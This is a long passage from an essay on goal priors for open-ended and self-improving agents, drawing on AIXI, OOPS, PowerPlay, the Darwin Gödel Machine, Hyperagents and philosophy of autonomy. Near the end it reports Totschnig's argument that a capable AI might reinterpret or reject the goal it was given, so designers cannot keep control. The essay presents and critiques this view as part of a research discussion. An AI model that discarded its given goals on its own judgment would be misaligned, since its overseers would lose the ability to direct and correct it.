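Studies of other kinds of ideas do compare models with people, and they mostly find that the models' ideas are less varied. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gives language models the background literature for a real paper and compares their ideas with the one in the paper. Across model families and scientific fields, the models' ideas covered a much narrower range, and too many of them combined or synthesised existing work. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ideas from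 separate sessions with language models tend to be less diverse than ideas from separate people. *IDEAFix* (2026) finds that different models produce similar solutions, which lean heavily towards digital technology.

Most of these studies sample answers independently, whereas *OMNI-EPIC* shows the model some earlier tasks and asks for something new. This should reduce simple repetition, and removing the archive of earlier tasks did make the tasks less diverse. It is less clear that showing earlier tasks would correct a general tendency to choose music over housework, because a model could satisfy every request for novelty by writing a hundred quite different musical tasks.

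### Who chose a learned prior?

When an engineer writes a goal prior, we can usually see what it favours. Frans and colleagues set each weight in their linear rewards to zero with 90% probability, and anyone who thinks this is too high can change it. By contrast, GPT-4o proposes music 13% of the time as a side effect of many decisions, most of which had nothing to do with goals for agents.

But people made those decisions. For a language model, they include which texts to collect and how to train on them. Lu and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings contributes to the bias they found, because raters prefer answers that seem engaging, and answers about resting or cleaning rarely do. In *OMNI-EPIC*, the researchers also chose the starting tasks, the wording of the requests, the number of similar tasks to retrieve and the robot.

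Even goals collected directly from people depend on the instructions those people receive. Davidson and colleagues asked for single-player games, so their data contain no two-player games. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, when another person was in the room, more than half of the tasks that people invented involved more than one player. A prior learned from the single-player bedroom games would therefore leave out what may be one of the most common kinds of human play. It would also leave out goals that are hard to score. Davidson and colleagues say it is not obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program.

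A learned prior can also be harder to inspect. If we can't calculate the probability of a goal, we have to estimate it by drawing samples, and rare goals are easy to miss. For a 95% chance of seeing a goal that comes up once in 10,000 draws, we need about 30,000 samples. If the goal doesn't appear, we don't know whether it is rare or the model would never propose it.

However, a language model's prior is easy to change, even for someone who can't retrain the model. Schaeffer and colleagues compared a plain request for a metaphor with several rewordings, such as telling the model that it is a poet who avoids clichés. With the rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify. The answers also became more varied on most of their similarity-based measures. But the effective number of different ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from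 3.3 to 4.0, and the rise was not statistically significant. Rewording the request seems to make the usual idea less dominant, but there is less evidence that it leads the model to produce many new ones.

This gives the designer a good deal of influence, but instead of listing goals, she can push the prior in a direction without knowing exactly where it will end up.

### The case for a human prior

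The main argument for learning a goal prior from people is that a universal space is otherwise too large to search. *OMNI-EPIC* points out that an algorithm able to create any environment could spend forever on tasks that are trivial, redundant or far too hard. Evolution produced intelligence without a model of interestingness, but took billions of years and an enormous amount of computation.

A good prior can greatly shorten an agent's search for tasks worth learning. Suppose that one random program in a million defines such a task, and that testing each program takes an hour of training. An agent that samples programs at random would need about 114 years on average to find the first one. If a language model proposes the programs and one in ten is worthwhile, the agent would need ten hours on average.

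Davidson and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They drew as many random programs from their grammar as the full search had examined, with each rule as common as it was in the human games. These programs filled few of the niches and had low fitness, so in this case using the right vocabulary in the right proportions wasn't enough. Removing the features that check whether a game is physically feasible, or whether its parts fit together, also made the results of the full search much worse. However, fitness is the researchers' own measure, and the random programs were not selected for it.

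*OMNI-EPIC* offers less direct support. Its comparison removes the requests for interesting tasks, but in every version a language model trained on human writing still proposes the tasks and writes the code. The experiment therefore measures what the requests add, not how the system would perform with a prior that didn't come from people.

The argument also supports strong priors in general more than it supports any particular one. A prior saves time by concentrating on some goals, which makes others slower to reach. Suppose the household robot takes its tasks from a model with the tendencies that Lu and colleagues measured in GPT-4o. About one proposal in 33 would involve relaxing or doing something around the house, compared with about one in three from the people in the study. If the robot is supposed to help with housework, its designer has a practical reason to change the prior, even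 though it came from human writing and makes the search possible.

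## Can an agent outgrow the goal prior it was given?

A household robot whose goal prior rarely proposes housework might still end up doing plenty of it if experience could change the prior. In prediction, forecasters who start with very different beliefs usually come to agree once they have seen enough of the same evidence. Statisticians say that the evidence "washes out" their priors. A goal prior can change too, but through a different process that can be much slower.

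### Twenty coin tosses or a million draws

Suppose a forecaster thinks a coin is either fair or certain to land heads every time. She starts with odds of 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, against the coin always landing heads. Each head is twice as likely if the coin always lands heads, so each one halves those odds. After 20 heads in a row the odds are even, and after 30 they are about a thousand to one in favour. Evidence that doubles the odds is worth one bit, so she needed 20 bits to reach even odds. A colleague who started at a billion to one against would need only ten more heads in a row to get there.

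The universal prior has a similar guarantee. Leike and Hutter explain that if a program generates a sequence of bits, the number of wrong predictions the prior makes is at most a multiple of the program's length, so changing the universal machine changes this limit by at most a constant.

This works because every toss is evidence about both hypotheses, including the one the forecaster thinks is almost certainly false. But no observation shows a goal to be false, so a goal's odds change only if the agent has a selection rule that changes them, for example by doubling the goal's weight each time the agent practises it successfully.

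An agent that learns only about goals it has tried needs 1,048,576 draws on average to first meet a goal with a probability of 2⁻²⁰, and there is about a 6% chance that it still hasn't met it after three million. If the rule doubles the goal's weight at each meeting and leaves the other weights unchanged, the second meeting takes another half a million draws on average, the third a quarter of a million, and so on. The goal becomes common after about two million draws, and the agent learns nothing about it for the first half of that time. If the goal were 10 bits less likely, this would take about a thousand times as long, whereas the forecaster would need ten more tosses.

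An agent can shorten the wait by learning about goals it hasn't tried. MAGELLAN, for instance, uses success at one goal to update its estimates for goals with similar wording. If practising "keep the lamp blue" raises the probability of drawing every lamp goal, "keep the lamp green" may become probable before the agent has ever drawn it. But the result depends on which goals the rule treats as similar, and the designer has to choose that too.

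### A prior that experience never corrects

An agent can also fail to outgrow a prior about matters of fact if its own choices determine what evidence it sees. Leike and Hutter show this for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI starts with a universal prior over environments, which covers every computable way the world might respond to its actions. It updates this prior on what it observes and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. The total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

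Leike and Hutter choose any computable policy, such as "stay in the hall", and define an environment that enforces it. While the agent stays in the hall, the environment behaves just as an ordinary universal prior would predict. If the agent leaves, it enters what they call "hell" and never receives reward again. They then build a "dogmatic prior" that gives this environment, say, 100 times as much weight as the ordinary universal prior. The dogmatic prior is still universal because every computable environment keeps some of its weight.

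An agent with this prior gives the hell environment a probability of about 99%. If ε is the ordinary prior's weight relative to the hell environment's, which is 0.01 here, then the most the agent can expect from leaving is:

[1/(1 + ε)] × 0 + [ε/(1 + ε)] × 1 < ε

So the agent stays in the hall if it expects a total reward of more than 0.01 there. The hell environment and the ordinary prior make identical predictions about the hall, so nothing that happens there changes the 99%. Even if the kitchen offered the maximum reward forever, the agent would never find out.

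Odds of 100 to 1 are mild for a forecaster who can look into the kitchen without risk, since less than 7 bits of evidence would overcome them. The bias also looks small in terms of program length, because programs for the ordinary universal machine become at most 7 bits longer on the dogmatic one. But 7 bits can fix an agent's behaviour permanently, even though a difference of 20 bits hardly matters to the forecaster in the long run.

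AIXI's estimate of how much reward its own policy will earn still converges to the truth, but AIXI learns little about actions it doesn't take. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a point for every bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets every third bit right, although random guessing would get half right. Leike and Hutter conclude that the bias of AIXI's prior "is retained indefinitely".

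The problem disappears in prediction tasks if the agent cares only about its next reward, because a threat of later punishment can't deter it. It also disappears if the prior covers only environments where the agent can always get back to any state, and the agent plans further ahead as time passes.

Leike and Hutter's theorem is about a prior over environments, so it doesn't directly apply to goals. AIXI never chooses a goal, because its rewards come from the environment. An agent that draws goals at random from a fixed prior also avoids AIXI's trap, since every goal with a positive probability comes up eventually. But an agent whose goal prior changes could enter a similar loop, in which the prior determines what the agent does, and that determines how the prior changes.

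A simple rule is enough to produce such a loop. Suppose an agent starts with two goals that are equally likely and equally easy, and doubles a goal's weight each time it practises that goal. After the first draw, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the goal it drew, and 4 to 1 if it draws the same goal again. The chance that it never draws the other goal is ⅔ × ⅘ × 8/9 × …, or about 42%, even though that goal's probability is above zero at every draw.

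### What would exploration mean for goals?

The remedy Leike and Hutter cite is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends, as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent does. In the long run, BayesExp's average performance approaches the best still available to it in any computable environment, whichever universal machine defines its prior.

To meet its standard, BayesExp has to take some actions that it already expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can meet it by entering a trap it cannot leave, where even the best available performance earns very little reward.

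One counterpart for goals would be to reserve a tenth of all draws for the starting prior, however experience changes the rest. In the example with two goals, the neglected goal would come up in at least 5% of draws, so the agent could not abandon it. The 20% of choices that MAGELLAN makes at random serve a similar purpose. But a goal with a starting probability of 2⁻²⁰ would be guaranteed only about one draw in ten million. A tenth of the agent's goals would also always come from the designer's prior. The designer can't avoid this by drawing the reserve evenly from all goals, because there is no uniform distribution over an infinite list.

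Exploration also reveals less about goals than about environments. A robot can find out whether the kitchen offers a reward by leaving the hall. If it tries an unusual goal, it learns whether it can achieve the goal, how much practice that takes and whether the skill is useful elsewhere, but it still needs a selection rule that defines which of these results count towards raising the goal's probability.

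Leike and Hutter also mention optimism, which for goals could mean treating every untried goal as promising. This would stop the agent from settling into a few familiar goals. But a universal space always contains infinitely many untried goals, so the agent would still need an order in which to try them.

### Searches that change their own odds

An agent can use what it has learned to make an unlikely program more likely, instead of waiting for it to come up by chance. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a system that does this, called OOPS, which he later used as a basis for one version of PowerPlay. OOPS receives tasks one at a time and looks for a single program that solves all of them so far. It builds each candidate program one instruction at a time, runs it as it grows, and gives it a share of the search time proportional to its probability.

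As in PowerPlay, each extra bit of program length doubles the search time. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the Sun, running at the limits of physics, might take a minute to find a 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps. He expects that, for centuries to come, OOPS will fail on similar problems that need 300-bit programs.

But a candidate program can change the probabilities of the instructions that come after it, and it can base those changes on solutions to earlier tasks. Schmidhuber tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Thirty disks take more than a billion moves, although a short program that calls itself can generate them all. When OOPS was given only this puzzle, it got no further than three disks in a week.

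Schmidhuber then started with an easier task, writing n ones followed by n twos. OOPS found a general solution in about a third of a day, and one for the Towers of Hanoi within a few more days. The final program has ten instructions. The first three look up the solution to the easier task and raise the probability of every instruction in it, and the other seven solve the puzzle. The whole program had a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹¹. Without the boost, the last seven instructions alone would have had a probability of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Even counting the three extra instructions, the earlier experience made the solution about 2,000 times as likely, a gain of 11 bits.

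The system could revise its odds partly because Schmidhuber had given it starting odds that favoured revision. Before the search, he raised the probabilities of six instructions, including all three that carry out the boost. That opening sequence then had a probability of about 1 in 330, compared with about 1 in 389,000 if all 73 instructions had been equally likely. He also chose the easier task, and he warns that a badly chosen sequence of tasks can take longer than tackling the final task directly.

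OOPS adjusts the probabilities of candidate solutions to tasks that people supply. PowerPlay also searches for tasks in this way, so adjusting its probabilities can change its goals. Schmidhuber proposes an adaptive variant that makes successful candidate programs more likely whenever the system accepts a task. Each candidate writes both a new task and a modified solver, so the update also favours tasks like those already accepted. He says this is justified to the extent that future successes resemble past ones. In the OOPS paper, he had been warier of updates with hand-picked sizes, because they can "quickly distort the initial bias".

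PowerPlay can also outgrow its starting language without any such update, because new candidates can reuse stored programs. Suppose its language has short words for "grue" and "bleen" but not for "green", so that "keep the lamp green" takes 24 bits. The system must first accept a task whose solution contains a routine for detecting green, written out in full. Later candidates can then call that routine, and the same goal might take only 8 bits, which would make it 65,536 times as likely as before.

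This is perhaps the best argument that an agent can outgrow its prior, and Schmidhuber goes further, suggesting that the solver could eventually help propose new tasks. However, the adaptive variant does not change PowerPlay's acceptance test. If no accepted task requires detecting green, there is no reason for the system to store the routine.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003, Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the change would be an improvement. But, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes, such a proof is relative to a specification of utility, so the machine needs a standard of improvement before it can change anything.

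Recent systems rely on tests instead of proofs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), an agent built on a language model edits its own code. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends this design by putting the part that performs tasks and the part that makes changes into a single Python program, which can edit all of its own code. Dream-RSI uses simulations built from its past discoveries to improve how it explores.

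| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language model, the tests, and the step that tells the agent what to improve |
| Dream-RSI | The policies it uses to explore | The underlying coding agent |
| Hyperagents, main experiments | The agent's code, including the procedure for making changes | The language model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds, and the rule for choosing which version to modify next |
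| Hyperagents, selection experiment | The same, plus the rule for choosing which version to modify next | The language model, the tasks, the scoring and the number of rounds |

Papers differ on how open-ended these systems are. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls both hyperagents and Gödel Agent "fully open-ended", and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent as searching the entire space of agent designs. Zhang and colleagues more cautiously say that every system built has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware or its objective. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports a related criticism, that current approaches hard-code the procedure for self-improvement and vary only what it works on. This criticism applies only partly to hyperagents, which can edit the procedure but not the test used to judge whether an edit helped.

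People also set the tasks in these experiments, so the agents were not choosing goals. But one task was to write reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot, and the agents' changes to themselves affected which reward programs they wrote. They practised on rewards for walking forward, then had to write a reward for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made it jump, while a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted by hand often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall. The difference in median scores was small (0.372 and 0.348) and not statistically significant. Still, the hyperagents reached this result by changing only the code around the language model, while the model and the Python language stayed the same.

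The selection experiment is closer to a test of whether a system can improve on poor starting odds. The hyperagents began by picking at random which earlier version to modify, and were free to rewrite this rule. Their average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for runs that kept picking at random and 0.532 for runs with a rule the researchers designed. Rewriting the rule closed about 60% of the gap between random picking and the researchers' rule, although with five runs of each kind none of the differences was statistically significant.

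Within a few rounds, all five runs with a rewritable rule produced some form of "upper confidence bound", a standard method that gives a bonus to options the system has tried less often. Because it appeared so early in every run, the method probably came more from the language model's training than from anything that happened during the runs. If so, the system replaced a prior its designers had written with one learned from human text.

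### The regress argument

There is a general argument that no agent can outgrow its designer's influence. If an agent's goal prior changes, it changes according to a rule the designer wrote. If the agent can rewrite that rule, it must follow another rule to do so, and however many levels of rules we add, the designer wrote the top one.

Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about self-improvement. They say that adding a higher-level system to improve the current one "merely shifts the issue upward" and leads to an infinite regress. They avoid this with a program that edits itself and so needs no higher level. But the program still has a first version, and each version produces the next, so a defender of the regress argument can argue that every goal the agent ever has can be traced back to what the designer wrote.

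This is true, but a goal can be traced back to the starting point without being explained by it. Suppose two identical robots go to different homes, one with a piano and one with a workshop, and end up with different goals. Their shared design can't explain the difference. The regress argument also applies to people, since nobody chose the dispositions they started learning with, yet few would conclude that experience has no influence on what people want. A more informative question is whether changing the starting prior or changing the experience has more effect on the goals an agent ends up with.

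A simple model shows that an agent may outgrow its goal prior or stay close to it. If the earlier agent with two equally easy goals adds 1 to a goal's weight after practising it, instead of doubling the weight, its choices follow a process called Pólya's urn. When both goals start with a weight of 1, the first goal's share of draws eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. When both start with a weight of 1,000, the share nearly always settles between 47% and 53%. The starting odds are even in both cases, so the difference comes from how much each experience counts compared with the starting weights, which the designer decides.

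In this model, an agent can also outgrow its prior without improving. An agent that starts with even odds and ends up spending 90% of its time on one goal does so only because of lucky early draws, which give it no reason to prefer that outcome.

Hyperagents provide some evidence that experience can matter more than the starting point, at least for skills. In one test, Zhang and colleagues had agents write programs to grade solutions to difficult mathematics problems. When the original agent made all the changes, the median improvement after 50 rounds was zero. Agents that had previously modified themselves while working on paper reviews and robot rewards improved substantially. Nearly all of the benefit came from their new procedures for making changes, rather than from the programs they had written for the earlier tasks. But across all the experiments, progress levelled off within a few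 hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest the cause may be the fixed tasks and scoring, which the agents could not edit.

The closest evidence about goals comes from the version of Absolute Zero that started from LeetCode problems. With experience, the starting tasks stopped affecting its coding scores but still affected its mathematics scores.

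## Is making a goal unlikely the same as ruling it out?

Suppose the household robot's designer doesn't want it to play the piano. She could give it a goal language that cannot express any piano goal, or a universal language and a goal prior in which "play the piano" has a probability of one in a trillion. Only the universal language leaves the robot free to play in principle, but in either case it will probably never play. Whether the difference matters depends on what we mean by a constraint.

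### Three kinds of constraint

A designer can constrain an agent's goals in at least three senses:

- Exclusion: the agent cannot draw the goal at all, because its probability is zero.
- Odds: the agent can draw the goal, but the designer has made it improbable.
- Explanation: the designer's decisions are the reason why the agent has these goals rather than others.

Ruling out a goal does not always help explain what a robot does. If a designer leaves out "collect moon rocks" but the robot would never have drawn that goal anyway, the omission explains nothing about its behaviour. If she allows only piano and woodwork, and the robot picks piano by a coin flip, her choice explains why it took up one of the two rather than juggling, but only the coin flip explains why it took up piano rather than woodwork.

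A universal language doesn't rule out any goal that a program can score using the interface, but it doesn't determine how likely each goal is to be chosen, or explain why.

### The case for leaving every goal possible

Unlike low probability, exclusion is permanent. If a goal has probability p at each draw, the chance of drawing it at least once in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This approaches 1 as n grows for any p above zero, but stays at zero if p is zero. Learning makes the difference larger, because a rule that doubles a goal's weight after each success can't raise a weight of zero. The agent could recover an excluded goal only by changing the language in which it expresses goals.

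A universal language also lets an agent draw goals that its designer never thought of. Someone who writes a list of goals has to think of each one. XLand's designers didn't have to write out every combination of their predicates, but they had to choose the predicates. In a universal language, the robot can build new concepts from basic operations, so it could draw "keep the lamp grue" even if nobody had thought of grue. This matters if Clune is right that people cannot list the useful stepping stones in advance.

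Shaping the odds without foreseeing the result is a weak form of control, and philosophers have imagined much stronger ones. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* discusses an android whose programmer sets its responses from moment to moment, so nothing it does is unexpected. *Zygote Argument Remixed* quotes Alfred Mele's story about Diana, a goddess who assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom. She has worked out from the laws of nature that it will grow into a person who, thirty years later, does exactly what she wants.

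A designer who chooses a broad goal prior is in neither position. If the robot tosses 24 coins to draw a goal, she doesn't know which of the 16,777,216 possible sequences it will get. She may be able to predict how often the robot will choose goals about lamps, but that gives her much less control than choosing its goals herself.

This argument gets weaker as the prior gets more peaked. A designer who gives one goal a probability of 99.9% can predict the next draw almost as well as if she had chosen it.

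### One in a trillion

The difference between ruling a goal out and making it very unlikely matters less for a robot with a limited lifetime. If the robot draws one goal a minute, it will take about 1.9 million years on average to draw a goal with a probability of one in a trillion. The chance of drawing that goal within ten years is about 1 in 190,000.

Suppose the robot's odds never change, and the goal has probability p on each draw. If the designer deletes the goal and scales up the other probabilities in proportion, the new robot draws goals with the same probabilities as the old robot would if the deleted goal never came up. Over n draws, the difference between the two robots is therefore no greater than the probability that the old robot draws the goal at least once, which is at most n × p. When n × p is tiny, making the goal this unlikely excludes it for practical purposes.

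Most goals in a universal language are this unlikely, because only finitely many can have a probability of one in a trillion or more. Together, though, the unlikely goals may not be negligible. Suppose they share half of the total probability. Half of the robot's draws will then produce one of them, although nobody could sensibly have expected that particular goal. Low odds can therefore keep the robot away from the piano without necessarily making it predictable.

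Whether a goal is excluded in practice also depends on the number of robots. A million robots running for ten years would make about 5.3 trillion draws, so they would draw the piano goal about five times. Odds of one in a trillion per draw are too high if the designer needs to be sure that no robot ever plays.

A goal's probability may also change with experience. Schmidhuber's OOPS made one solution about 2,000 times as likely by reusing an earlier one. A similar boost would cut the average wait for the piano goal from 1.9 million years to about 950 years, which is still far too long for one robot. Such an increase helps the robot only if it is large enough and comes while the robot is still running.

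### A library of every possible book

Even if the agent had unlimited time, a space that contains every goal would not select any of them. In *The Library of Babel*, Jorge Luis Borges imagines a library that contains every possible book of a fixed length in an alphabet of 25 symbols. The library includes a faithful catalogue of its contents, thousands of false catalogues, and a proof that the false ones are false.

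At first, the librarians are overjoyed. Thousands of them set out to find their "Vindications", books that justify a person's life. The Vindications exist, but the narrator says the chance of finding one's own "can be computed as zero".

A book in this library has 1,312,000 characters. Each character takes about 4.6 bits to specify, so picking out one book takes about 6.1 million bits, as much information as writing it from scratch. Directions to a book are therefore no shorter, on average, than the book itself, so owning the library saves a reader no work.

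*The Artifice of Babel* recounts how the philosopher W. V. Quine took this idea further. If we write everything in a two-character code and cut the books into strips of 17 characters, we can produce the whole library by combining only 131,072 different strips. But producing *Hamlet* by combining strips at random would be no easier than finding a readable copy in the library. Quine then reduces the library to two volumes, one containing a dot and the other a dash. We can spell out every truth by repeating and alternating the two, so all the information is in the order in which we use them.

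Similarly, knowing that a robot could draw any goal in a universal goal language does not help us predict what it will do. For that we need to know the goal prior, the selection rule and the result of the draw. Borges, in his 1939 essay *The Total Library*, describes such a library as one "which chance would organize and which would eliminate intelligence". This also fairly describes a robot that draws programs uniformly up to some maximum length.

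The library argument shows that universality doesn't select the goals, but it leaves open how much of the selecting the designer does. When the robot tosses 24 coins to draw a goal, the tosses provide the 24 bits that pick it out. The designer provides the code that turns tosses into goals, and that code determines how many tosses each goal needs. The information could also come from experience, for example if the robot's home determines which goals it keeps.

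Borges's story also casts doubt on how well exclusion works. Some librarians, called Purifiers, destroy millions of books that they consider useless. The narrator thinks people exaggerate the damage, because every lost book has several hundred thousand near-copies that differ only by a letter or a comma. (He is too cautious. Changing one character in a book can produce 31,488,000 others.)

Goals have near-copies too, so if the designer deletes every program she can find for "play the piano", the language may still contain "play the piano and then close the lid". By Rice's theorem, no general test can determine for every program whether it rewards playing. She could remove the piano from the interface, but this would also prevent goals such as dusting it. In a universal language, making a goal unlikely may therefore be easier than ruling it out.

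### A short list and a universal language

To compare ruling a goal out with making it unlikely, suppose two household robots each draw one goal a minute. The list robot draws with equal probability from 16 goals, including "tidy the hall". The universal robot can draw any goal that can be written in a universal language, but its prior gives "tidy the hall" a probability of 99.9%. The prior divides the remaining 0.1% among programs by length, so a goal with a 20-bit program gets 0.1% of 2⁻²⁰. Suppose each of the other 15 goals on the list needs a 20-bit program.

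| | List robot | Universal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Number of possible goals | 16 | Infinite |
| Chance of drawing "tidy the hall" | 6.25% | 99.9% |
| Chance that two draws in a row are different | 94% | 0.2% |
| Average wait for another goal on the list | 16 minutes | About 2,000 years |
| Average wait for a 30-bit goal not on the list | It never comes up | About 2 million years |

The universal robot is freer in the sense that it rules out no goal its language can express. If we compare odds instead, the list robot is freer, at least for the 16 goals on its list. The universal robot has better odds for goals outside the list, but that advantage is of no use to a robot that lasts ten years.

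The reason a robot has one goal rather than another depends on which goals we compare. If the list robot is cleaning windows, its designer is the reason it is not proving theorems, but chance is the reason it is not tidying the hall. If the universal robot is tidying the hall, its designer is the reason almost every other goal was not drawn. On the one draw in 1,000 that gives it a different goal, chance has much more to do with which goal it gets.

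Someone who lived with both robots would probably think the list robot was freer. But a defender of universality could rightly object that the comparison is unfair, because the universal robot's problem is its prior rather than its language. The designer could easily do better by starting with the list robot, keeping 99.9% of the probability on its list, and spreading the other 0.1% over a universal language. Each goal on the list would still have a probability of at least 6.24%, and no goal that the language can express would be excluded.

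The combined robot shows that universality can require very little sacrifice. But universality may also change very little, since the robot would leave its list only about once in 1,000 draws.

### Changing only the prior

A more systematic way to measure a designer's influence is to change the goal prior and keep everything else the same. Suppose a researcher builds many copies of a robot with the same language, learning method and selection rule, and puts them in identical homes. Half start with a prior P and half with a prior Q. After a year, she measures the average share of time that each group spends on each goal g, and calculates:

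D = ½ Σ |μ_P(g) − μ_Q(g)|

Here μ_P(g) is the average share for the robots that started with P, and μ_Q(g) is the average for those that started with Q. D is 0 if the two groups divide their time the same way and 1 if they have no goals in common. For example, if one group spends 60% of its time on housework and 40% on music, and the other spends 30% and 70%, D is 0.3. The researcher could then keep the prior fixed and change the homes. If D is then 0.5, these homes mattered more than these priors.

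The test would help settle a disagreement in the comments on *free agents*, a forum post about an agent that starts with an evaluation chosen by its designer and revises it by reasoning. A commenter calls the starting evaluation "extremely central" and suspects the post neglects it because its author expects all such agents to end up in roughly the same place. If that expectation is right, D should shrink towards zero as the agents gain experience.

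Averages can leave out a lot, though. The earlier agent has two goals and adds 1 to a goal's weight each time it practises that goal. If one group of these agents starts with weights of 3 and 1, and the other with 1 and 3, each group's average share stays at its starting value. The groups therefore spend an average of 75% and 25% of their time on the first goal, and D is 0.5. D is also 0.5 if all the starting weights are 1,000 times larger.

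The small weights give the designer as much influence over the average as the large ones, but much less control over any one robot, because individual robots vary much more with them, as in the earlier example.

Bendib and colleagues ran a similar comparison, changing only the prior over training rewards. But people set the test tasks, so the results show how the prior affected the robots' skills rather than which goals the robots would choose.

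D also depends on which priors the researcher compares. Because no goal prior is neutral, she has no measure of the robot's behavior without any influence to subtract from what it does. A prior that produces housework goals in 3% of draws seems restrictive compared with one that produces them in 32%, but permissive compared with one that produces them once in a billion draws. The test can measure how much difference it made to choose P instead of Q, but not what share of the robot's goals came from the designer. The researcher could try several priors that a sensible designer might have used. If D is small for every pair, the choice among them didn't matter much.

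### When is a goal the agent's own?

A designer can strongly influence an agent without necessarily undermining its autonomy. *Autonomy* (2007) summarises the view of the philosopher Pim Haselager, for whom autonomy depends on whether a robot's goals are its own. A goal is the robot's own if it comes from the ongoing process by which the robot's body and control system keep it in a stable working state. A robot that regulates its energy level has a goal of its own, even though it cannot ignore that goal.

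On this view, a robot with only one possible goal could own it, because the robot's success or failure depends on that goal. The universal robot might draw the goal "keep the lamp grue" but not own it, because the lamp's colour makes no difference to how well the robot survives. Allowing every goal, or making all goals equally likely, would not make that goal the robot's own.

Mele thinks the history of an agent's values can matter to whether the agent deserves credit or blame. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) describes manipulators who replace the values of two small children overnight. Mike, a little rascal, wakes up with kind values and does something kind. Mickey, a kind boy, wakes up with a rascal's values and does something unkind. Mele is reluctant to credit Mike or blame Mickey, partly because without the manipulation there would have been "no chance" of Mike's kind act and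 "little chance" of Mickey's unkind one.

Mele's reasoning resembles the change-the-prior test, because he compares what each child did with what the same child would have done with different values. He also seems to treat a small chance much like no chance. But he does not discuss that distinction, and he has other reasons, such as how much the new values differed from the old ones.

The manipulators also replace values that the children already had, whereas a designer who chooses a robot's first goal prior replaces nothing. A closer comparison is Athena, an imaginary woman who comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs, desires and values. She can give up any of her values immediately. Mele isn't sure that such a being is possible, but he argues that if it is, Athena may hold her values autonomously.

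In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä use Mele's earlier work to argue that a robot's history as an engineered product could undermine its autonomy, even if engineers gave it every mental capacity that responsibility requires. This objection concerns explanation, so a universal language would not answer it. Mele is undecided about a similar case, in which technicians give a complete psychology to a body that has never been conscious.

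The power to shed a value may not be enough either. *Beyond History* (Weimer, 2009) describes Beth, who has made herself addicted to heroin as an experiment. She has the willpower to quit if she decides she should, but the addiction keeps her from ever thinking rationally about whether to quit. Weimer considers her as stuck as Alice, another addict, who has decided to quit but can't.

He contrasts them with Martin Luther, who reportedly said he could do no other than stand by his beliefs. Luther may have held those beliefs autonomously even if he couldn't give them up at the time, provided he could have recognised and responded to good evidence against them.

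So having alternatives is neither necessary nor sufficient for autonomy. The universal robot is a little like Beth, because its language can express endless alternatives that its prior makes very unlikely. The comparison isn't exact, since Beth is unable to reflect rationally, not just unlikely to. But Weimer requires the disposition to reflect as well as the ability, and whether an agent has that disposition depends partly on how likely it is to reflect.

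Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that an agent is not autonomous if its goal is "predetermined and immutable". A universal goal language avoids fixing one goal. But Totschnig adds in a footnote that if an agent sets its own goals according to a given order of preferences, that order is still a fixed final authority. The same seems true of a fixed goal prior and selection rule, however many goals the agent can express.

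Totschnig thinks an agent becomes fully autonomous by revising its goals as it learns about the world. An artificial intelligence with a general understanding of the world, he thinks, might reinterpret the goal it was given or stop considering it valid. For example, a robot told to remove phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed in, would have to work out what to do when it learned that phlogiston doesn't exist. He concludes that designers cannot expect to keep control by defining the goal wisely.

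He is too quick to treat unpredictable reinterpretation as self-government, since a robot with a faulty sensor could also misread its goal in unexpected ways. But if he is right that goals can change their meaning, excluding a goal may be less permanent than defenders of universality assume. The list robot might come to see playing the piano as part of keeping the hall pleasant, even though its designer left the piano off the list. Such reinterpretation is more likely for a goal stated in words than for one written as a program, because the interpreter that runs the program calculates the same score whatever the robot believes.
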